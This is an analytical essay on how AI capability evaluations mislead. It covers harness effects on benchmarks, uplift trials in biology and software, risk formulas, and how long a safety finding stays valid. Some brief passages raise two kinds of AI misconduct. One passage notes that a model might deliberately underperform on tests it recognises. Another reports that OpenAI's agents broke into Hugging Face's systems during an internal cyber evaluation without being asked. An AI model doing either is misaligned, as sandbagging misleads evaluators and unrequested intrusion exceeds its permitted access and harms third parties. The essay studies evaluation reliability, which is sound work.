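ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by how efficiently the player solves them. The organisation behind it tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same day in September 2026. In the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, with total costs rounded to the nearest $1,000:

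| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Switching from the Standard harness to the other adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. A forecaster who saw only the Standard results would conclude that reasoning effort makes a large difference to this model, but in the other harness it makes almost none.

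OpenAI had raised the issue in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped older moves once the record grew long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score and ran this test itself, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

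Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. Astra's best score in that harness was 62.7%, which is about eight times Sol's score rather than thirteen times.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks, and its hypotheses were published in advance. In the most extreme case, Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks differed by 28 points between harnesses when runs affected by a software fault were excluded. With those runs counted as failures, the difference was 14 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results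 did not support this. One harness had different tools from the other two, and he switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the figures may not apply to normal use.

On some coding tests, the harness has little effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3% of the variation in success to the harness, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. For two of its three models, accuracy barely changed between harnesses. Token use could still differ widely, and Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

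Noise can also look like a harness effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks. But when the researchers repeated one test without changing anything, the score rose by 13 points, a difference of only two tasks.

A larger analysis helps to explain the mixed results. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied about 30,000 runs on 22 benchmarks to see whether rankings would hold up under different conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was at least 0.94 for rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its harness. For rankings of the models alone, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.1, because the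 missing information is how the models perform with other harnesses. Benchmark rankings are therefore more reliable for a buyer choosing a finished product than for a forecaster who wants to know which model is stronger.

### Can a test show what a model cannot do?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on capability. A failed test shows that an ability is missing only if the evaluators brought out everything the model could do, and no known method can confirm this. Someone may later find a better prompt, tool or fine-tuning method. A model might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Fine-tuning can expose this when evaluators have examples of the skill, but they have none for an attack that nobody has invented.

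Tests with larger budgets can still underestimate what a model can do. When a score stops rising, the model may have reached its limit, or the harness may be limiting it. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what extra computing can achieve.

One reply is that safety decisions about misuse only need to cover what a plausible attacker could get out of the model before the next test, not the most it could ever do. Evaluators may have advantages over that attacker, such as access to a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart accept that misuse testing could work this way, but they think current evaluations fall short. Evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a government, and they lose most of their advantage if someone steals or publishes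 the model.

Evaluators can also add a stated safety margin. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. AISI's cyber results show how large the buffer might have to be. Suppose a developer considers an 80% time horizon of eight hours dangerous and starts protective measures at four hours. A test with 2.5 million tokens gives two hours, so the measures would not start, even though the model reaches 14 hours with 50 million tokens. The developer would need at least a sevenfold margin to cover that difference, or could test with the larger budget and keep a smaller margin for untried methods.

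Barnett and Thiergart object that such margins depend on warning signs appearing well before dangerous abilities, but a new elicitation method could bring out both at once. This is a strong objection to any fixed margin, but developers can reduce the risk by measuring how scores change with larger budgets and across several harnesses. This gives a conditional bound that an attacker with a given budget and known methods probably could not exceed. The bound does not cover a model that acts on its own and uses abilities its evaluators never found.

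Strong elicitation also takes time and money. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers have far less time with new models before release, and computing costs are rising sharply.

### When a score overstates what ordinary users get

The opposite error is to treat a score from a generous setup as normal performance. In half of McFadyen and colleagues' runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct and could try again. People who ask hard questions usually have nobody to mark the answers, so they can't give the model this feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25 points with the feedback and 9 without it.

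The study also gave credit if any submission in a run was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, so a patient who read only the final answer would miss the better one.

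The right score for a forecast depends on who will be using the model. A forecast of attacks by a well-funded group should use results from large budgets and many attempts, while a forecast of productivity in ordinary offices should use results obtained with the budget, harness and number of attempts that office workers normally have.

The setup that produces the higher score can also be the cheaper one. Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 cost less than its 62.7% score. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use the two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so the Standard harness may understate how well the model performs in those products.

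## When a test result no longer shows the real effect or risk

Even a recent score from a realistic test can mislead, because decisions usually depend on outcomes outside the test, such as how quickly people finish their work or how often an attack succeeds. The relationship between the score and these outcomes can change while the score stays correct.

### What risk depends on

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. The risk from a model depends on its uplift for dangerous tasks, but also on who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold, what attackers could do anyway and how well defenders respond. A simple formula combines these components. If N people attempt a certain kind of attack each year, the expected number of successes is

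R = N × p × [1 + u × (k − 1)] × (1 − d)

Here p is an attacker's chance of success without AI, k is the uplift (the factor by which AI help multiplies that chance), u is the share of attackers who get this help, and d is the share of otherwise successful attacks that defenders stop. To get help, an attacker needs access to the model and a way past its safeguards, so u is the share of attackers with access multiplied by the share of that group whom the safeguards fail to stop.

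In a made-up case, 100 attackers each have a 1% chance of success without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by five. Half the attackers have access to the AI, safeguards stop nine in ten of those with access, and defenders stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

| Change | Share of attackers who get help | Expected successes per year |
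|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.60 |
| Someone publishes a way around the safeguards | 50% | 1.50 |
| An equally capable model without safeguards becomes free to download | 100% | 2.50 |
| Defenders stop 80% of attacks instead of 50% | 5% | 0.24 |
| Better tutorials raise the success rate without AI to 2% | 5% | 1.08 |

AI capability is the same in every row, but the highest risk is about ten times the lowest. A fall in uplift doesn't show that risk has fallen. In the last row, attackers without AI succeed more often than before, while attackers with AI still succeed 5% of the time before any defence, so the uplift falls from 5 to 2.5. The risk still rises by 80%, because 95% of attackers have no AI help.

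The number of attackers can change too. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's blog post, argues that AI help could make weapons programmes more tempting to groups that already had some chance of success. The formula also treats its components as independent, but they probably aren't. For example, the attackers who get past the safeguards may be the most skilled.

Biological attacks require many steps, and a model may help with only some of them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of earlier research, argues for assessing the whole process, including materials, skills and laboratories, rather than the model alone. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Anthropic's models could design DNA that would assemble into a dangerous virus, or DNA that would pass suppliers' screening, but not DNA that did both. Testing the two skills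 separately would have overstated the danger.

Uplift ratios also have a ceiling. In a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold for concern was a fivefold uplift. The group without AI scored 25%, so even a perfect score of 100% would have been only a fourfold uplift. The measured uplift was 2.53-fold. If people without AI get better at such a task, a fixed ratio becomes harder to reach, though the plans made with AI may be as good as before or better.

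### OpenAI's cyber classifications

A developer's risk level usually describes what a model could do without safeguards, which mainly affects k in the formula. OpenAI's framework has two such levels, High and Critical. In biology, High means that a model can substantially help novices create known threats, and Critical means that it can help experts develop new ones.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and did so as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. A company that planned its defences around the High level in February was relying on an outdated assumption within seven months.

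Those seven months do not measure how fast cyber capability grew. The first classification was precautionary, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have been below the High threshold. Each level also covers a wide range of capability, so a model can improve a great deal and stay at the same level.

The higher label also doesn't mean that the danger from outside users rose by the same amount. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Both measures reduce the share of attackers who get help, but they do much less to stop a model from acting on its own inside the company. During an internal cyber evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any outside user asking them to.

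### A virology threshold that experts expected after 2030

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of how particular test results would change estimates of the risk of an epidemic. 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates assuming that language models had reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

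One of these capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about solving problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it. On the test as a whole, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own fields.

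The table gives the median estimates of annual risk. The superforecasters' figures come from *AI and Biological Risk*.

| Assumption about AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| Models match the top team on the VCT | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Models help 10% of non-experts make influenza virus, and also help with attack plans and obtaining DNA | 2.3% | 3% |

Summaries were most likely to quote the 0.3% figure, but it depended on the belief that the VCT threshold was years away. Suppose an expert gave a 10% chance that models would pass it by early 2026, and put the risk at 1.5% if they did. An overall risk of 0.3% then implies a risk of about 0.17% if they did not. On learning that o3 had passed, this expert should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

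Later estimates did not rise like this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey for another study, in which the institute put a similar question to 77 people after August 2025. Their median was again 0.3%. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage and 30 of the 77 were superforecasters. Even so, a fivefold rise in perceived risk would probably have been visible. Perhaps people give a test more weight while passing it is still hypothetical. Or they may have assumed that a model able to pass would also bring other advances, and then saw that o3 had not.

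The first study also shows how much safeguards matter when capability stays the same. The experts' median risk estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their leading models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove almost 90% of the risk above the 0.3% baseline.

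Anyone who quotes the 0.4% therefore has to check that the measures are in force. When *AI and Biological Risk* appeared, many DNA suppliers had no strong legal duty to screen. The estimates are also rough. The experts estimated a lower risk if half of non-experts could make a virus (1.25%) than if models passed a written virology test (1.5%), although the first is much closer to an actual attack. With 46 experts, this difference could easily be noise.

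### Novices on a computer and in a laboratory

The VCT measures what a model knows, but the risk estimates depend on what people can do with that knowledge. Two studies from February 2026 tested what novices could do with models from mid-2025, and got very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and with only the internet, while 47 with science and programming backgrounds each worked under one condition. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better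 working alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Despite safeguards, 89.6% reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The AI group could use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

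The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

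Too few people completed the core tasks for the main comparison to be informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that improvement would require about 320 people per group, four times as many as they had.

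After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that AI helps. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could plausibly reduce success by about a quarter or more than double it. The AI group also made more partial progress, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

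The gap between 4.16 and 1.42 probably comes from the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work. The models' age cannot explain it, because both studies used models of the same generation. Novices may not notice when a model is wrong, and in the DNA task the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Within the AI group, heavy users were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

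### What the laboratory trial cannot tell about later models

The models changed during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The paper came out in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

Nobody knows how fast uplift in a laboratory grows. A single trial measures the level of uplift but not its growth rate, so a forecaster can't use it to extend a trend or to show that the level has stayed the same. Better models might make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences but still be unable to teach someone how to handle cells. Alternatively, uplift might rise suddenly once models stop making the one error that blocks most novices.

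Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, because newer models have been built for biology and people are getting better at using AI. Their upper limit of 2.62 is for the average task and for novices with four hours of AI training who used the models available that summer, so it does not apply to a trained biologist. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project.

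In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters who did not yet know the trial's result gave median forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. In the same field, then, people expected models to pass a virology test years later than they did, and also overestimated how much models would help novices. A forecaster who concluded from the first error that AI always exceeds expectations would have overestimated the help to novices even more.

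The respondents also estimated how a repeat of the trial would change the risk of an outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3% if success stayed at 5% in both groups. It was 0.7% if success rose to 25% with AI, a fivefold uplift, and 1.3% if success rose to 50%. The formula above gives similar figures, 0.7% and 1.2%, if a third of attackers get the help. The respondents did not use this formula, and they may have had other reasons for expecting risk to grow more slowly than uplift. For example, their definition also covered accidental leaks, which might happen as often whether or not novices have AI.

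Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the real result, 26 lowered their risk estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected a repeat of the trial to find a success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts of slow change rest on one weak measurement, and a new trial could quickly show them to be wrong.

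### Programmers who were slower with AI

Uplift trials of ordinary work become outdated in similar ways. The clearest example is in software, where METR tried to repeat its own trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers had worked on large, well-known open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly chose which ones could be done with AI. For those tasks, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

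The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so that a negative value means AI saved time. They adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, using forecasts that the programmers made before the random assignment. S was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. A job that took 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 with it.

The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed they had saved 20%. A job that would otherwise have taken 100 minutes took them 119, but they thought it had taken 80, underestimating the time by a factor of 1.5. Outside experts did no better. On average, economists forecast a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists forecast 38%.

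Becker and colleagues found evidence that several features of the setting contributed to the slowdown. The programmers already knew their projects very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the AI tools were unreliable enough that the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, AI agents could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark that checks only whether the program works would count many of those attempts as successes.

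The result measured AI's effect on experts, not on all programmers. Becker and colleagues expected that AI might help a great deal with small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they thought it quite possible that later models would speed up even these experts. By early 2026, many programmers had already replaced the tools used in the study, so anyone quoting "AI makes programmers 19% slower" needed to say when the result was measured.

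### Why repeating the trial did not settle the matter

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

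Both intervals include zero effect, but METR's main worry was who had taken part. More programmers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if programmers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI cuts the time by 10% on six of a programmer's ten tasks and by 60% on the other four, and all ten would take equally long without it. The true saving is 30%, but if the programmer submits only the first six tasks, the trial measures 10%. Randomisation cannot correct for this because the withheld tasks are never randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

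The bias also grows as AI improves, because people who gain more from it are less willing to give it up. A repeat of this kind of trial therefore tends to miss the change it is meant to detect. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably increased the bias. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which makes the time spent on a single task hard to define.

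METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", but the February update calls the same data only very weak evidence for the size of any increase. The update's caution fits the intervals better. METR bases its belief in a larger effect mostly on interviews, and the first trial showed how unreliable programmers' impressions of their own speed can be.

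*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, gives some idea of how much the withheld tasks might have added. It found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a large benefit. Their predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, and withholding tasks with a large predicted benefit would lower the average. But for the true speed-up to be 30%, the withheld tasks would have to benefit far more than the promising ones that programmers did submit.

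Neither trial shows how much the models of late 2026 help. The first used tools from before AI agents were in wide use, and the second lost many of the people and tasks that could have shown a large effect. The difference between the two results is not a growth rate either, because the participants, projects and pay all changed.

### Working backwards from the amount of code

Because trials have become harder to run, researchers have turned to records of output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day to its software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate how much more an Anthropic researcher gets done. Every model he used for the estimate showed AI coding tools alone more than doubling a researcher's output, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before.

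The estimate is well below eight because coding is only part of research. Suppose, for illustration, that research output grows with the square root of the amount of code if all else stays the same. Eight times the code then gives about 2.8 times the output. If half of the new code is padding, the useful amount is four times as large, which gives twice the original output.

This assumption about quality is the weak point. In Becker and colleagues' trial, when programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task but took longer to finish. The same measure of output would have shown a large gain. Better models may since have made the extra code more useful, but the amount of code doesn't measure usefulness. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree, and only Claude checked the calculations.

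### Do benchmark horizons overstate real work?

The evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI does in practice grew stronger when companies began publishing records of their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI released monthly data on how often AI completed tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google published a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI released a longer series with a revised method in November. Naam used these records to calculate the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between benchmark-based horizons and real work.

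At an 80% success rate, the internal records give a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with benchmark-based estimates of roughly nine hours and six hours, respectively. A manager relying on the benchmarks might expect AI to finish an afternoon's research work four times out of five, but the internal records suggest it would succeed far less often.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure before making this comparison, because some failures come from ambiguous or impossible tasks or broken tools rather than from the model. Without the adjustment, the gap would be wider. Naam says the uncertainty in the adjustment does not change his overall conclusions.

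An 80% horizon, however, is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. If these make up 10% of the tasks, the model must succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the success curve used in earlier examples, with a slope of 0.86, this divides its 80% horizon by 2.2. A 15% share would divide it by five. An adjustment that misses some of these tasks would leave much of the gap in place, even if the model's ability were the same as on the benchmark.

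Another objection to Naam is that METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the field might be much faster. According to Naam, METR estimates that this difference can be as large as a factor of ten. If OpenAI's and Google's records reflect how long such an expert would take, dividing the gaps by ten reduces them to 3.3 and 4.1. That would still be a substantial overstatement, but most of the original gap would come from using different definitions of a task's length.

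Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations, since he converts index scores into horizons instead of using measured ones. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of about three hours for Mythos Preview, 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Comparing these figures avoids the conversion, but it sets an older Anthropic model against newer OpenAI ones, so it probably understates the gap.

Naam's most serious claim is that the gap is widening. A forecaster could correct for a constant gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. But if real work improved only half as fast, doubling every eight months, the gap would grow from 33 to 93 within a year, and no fixed correction would work for long.

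A widening gap could also come from a change in the tasks. As models improve, researchers may stop recording easy jobs as separate tasks and give AI harder ones of the same length. The measured horizon would then rise too slowly, for much the same reason that METR's second trial probably underestimated the speed-up. To test this, OpenAI could run its newest model on a fixed sample of tasks from the start of the year. If the model did far better on them than expected from the monthly records, harder tasks would explain part of the slow growth.

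The internal figures are still a better guide than benchmark horizons for planning staff or budgets, because real work includes unclear instructions and broken tools. These figures are less useful for judging misuse, because an attacker can choose targets that suit the model, try many times and ignore the failures. The attacker can therefore succeed with a model that falls well short of an 80% success rate on a company's ordinary tasks.

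## How long a safety finding stays valid and when to test again

AI companies often keep their existing safeguards because tests showed that a model was below the threshold for some dangerous capability. Such a finding holds only until capability reaches that threshold, so its value depends on how far below the threshold the model was, how fast capability is growing, and how long the company needs to respond.

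### How many months are left

Let C be the measured capability and K the dangerous level, both on a scale where capability grows by doubling, such as the time horizon. Capability must double log₂(K/C) times to reach the threshold, and each doubling takes T months. The developer then subtracts the age of the measurement, a, and the time r that it needs to retest and act on the result:

V = T × log₂(K/C) − a − r

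V is the number of months the developer can still wait before it starts the next test.

Suppose a developer's best model measured at a quarter of the threshold, so K/C is 4 and the threshold is two doublings away. The test was two months ago, and retesting and acting would take three more months. V is then 8 − 2 − 3 = 3 months if capability doubles every four months, but 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 month if it doubles every three.

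Now a better harness doubles what the model can do. K/C falls to 2, and V becomes −1 month at the slower pace and −2 months at the faster one. The finding no longer justifies waiting, because even at the slower pace the model will reach the threshold in two months, and the developer needs three months to respond.

The formula treats C as exact. If the typical measurement error is 0.4 doublings, as in earlier examples, a developer that accepts only a 10% chance of having underestimated the model must allow for about half a doubling of error (1.28 × 0.4). At a four-month doubling time, that allowance equals two months, which shortens the original three months to one.

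T also depends on what the finding is about. For a claim about a company's best model, T is the doubling time of that company's models, including those it uses only internally. For a claim about one released model that nobody retrains, only better harnesses, better tools or larger budgets can raise C. These improvements come at irregular intervals, so the finding might stay valid for years or become outdated within a day.

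### When the formula fails

A sudden jump of J doublings removes J × T months at once. In the first example, a new model one doubling better than expected would remove four months when only three remained. Developers can allow for a jump if they know its size beforehand, but they rarely do.

Some dangerous capabilities are not measured on a scale that gives a doubling time. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists in a well-funded team's effort to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. A developer can judge that a model does not yet meet this threshold, but it has no doubling time from which to estimate when a later model will.

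The threshold K may be uncertain. If its true value could be half or twice the assumed one, the finding could expire T months earlier or later. Developers can also change the threshold, as Anthropic did for new weapons in May 2026. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its August risk report, Anthropic accepted that its models may give attackers significant uplift, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to track the danger more closely, and replacing an expert is a different danger from helping one. But raising K makes a finding last longer without any new evidence about the model, so findings from before and after the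 change are not comparable.

### Intervals, triggers and tests before release

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It also set a buffer, so that a model would fail the tests while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of being dangerous. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Crox estimated, a fourfold increase takes about seven months and a sixfold increase about nine. A model that barely passed one test would therefore reach the danger level about two months after the next test triggered by compute growth.

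Anthropic had trouble following the rule. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that it could not confidently predict with its methods whether the sixfold buffer held. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

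The current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks in research automation or high-stakes misalignment. Each report describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must do an extra analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than any already analysed, or if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds. In the second case it has 30 days from the determination, so a slow determination delays the analysis.

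The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI combines all three kinds of rule. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market and lighter tests at trigger points during development, which they can define by time or training compute. They also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

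A fixed interval of I months is long enough to be practical and short enough to be safe only if capability stays below the threshold until the developer has finished the next test and acted on it. That requires

K/C ≥ 2^((I + r)/T)

With three months to retest and act, the threshold must be at least this many times the measured capability:

| Interval between tests | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
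|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Anthropic's first policy) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 months (longest in Anthropic's current policy; EU code) | 8.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 months (Illinois) | 32 | 13 | 4.4 |

METR measured the seven-month doubling time for time horizons since 2019, and its figure for models since 2024 is close to three months. A model at a quarter of the threshold can safely go six months without a new test only at the slowest of these rates. An annual audit can check whether a developer follows its own procedures, which change slowly, but it is too infrequent to keep a capability finding current unless the model is very far below the threshold.

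The gap between a report's coverage date and its publication adds to the lag. Anthropic's August report described the situation a month before publication, and thezvi (2026) comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. At a four-month doubling time, one month of growth is a factor of 1.2, so the interval between reports matters more than this delay. Stating the coverage date still helps readers work out the age of the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside four companies, also gives exact dates for its assessment, 16 February to 16 March.

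Testing before each release requires no fixed schedule, and the results are most current when outsiders first get the model. But it misses models that a company keeps internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic does not plan to release. A rule tied only to public release would never require anyone to test that model, even though Anthropic's staff may use it to build its successors.

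### METR's review of a "very low" risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low on the grounds that Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, was far from being able to automate all of Anthropic's AI research. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as weapons development.

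Anthropic's tests no longer gave much support for ruling out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model came close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, above the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic had chosen for ruling out this equivalence. Under the validity formula, a safety finding based on that test would have no time left. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. The threshold was a probability above 50%, and according to the report, none of them thought the model met it.

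In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agrees that the risk was very low but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Staff who saw a 1% chance would have given the same answer as those who saw a 45% chance, so the answers cannot support a rating of "very low".

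The way Anthropic handled the answers added to the doubt. Five of the 16 people first chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either meant a different threshold or changed their minds, although one never directly answered the question. It did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied low risk, so any mistakes in that direction would have stayed in the results. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and in one table it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical because programmers in its own trial had badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

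METR also found a gap in the argument, because ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. AI could carry out all the experiments while people still chose the direction. Later evidence supports this objection, since by October METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, without full automation. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, though it thought this order was likely.

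METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Because the model had not changed, those months of use strengthened the finding.

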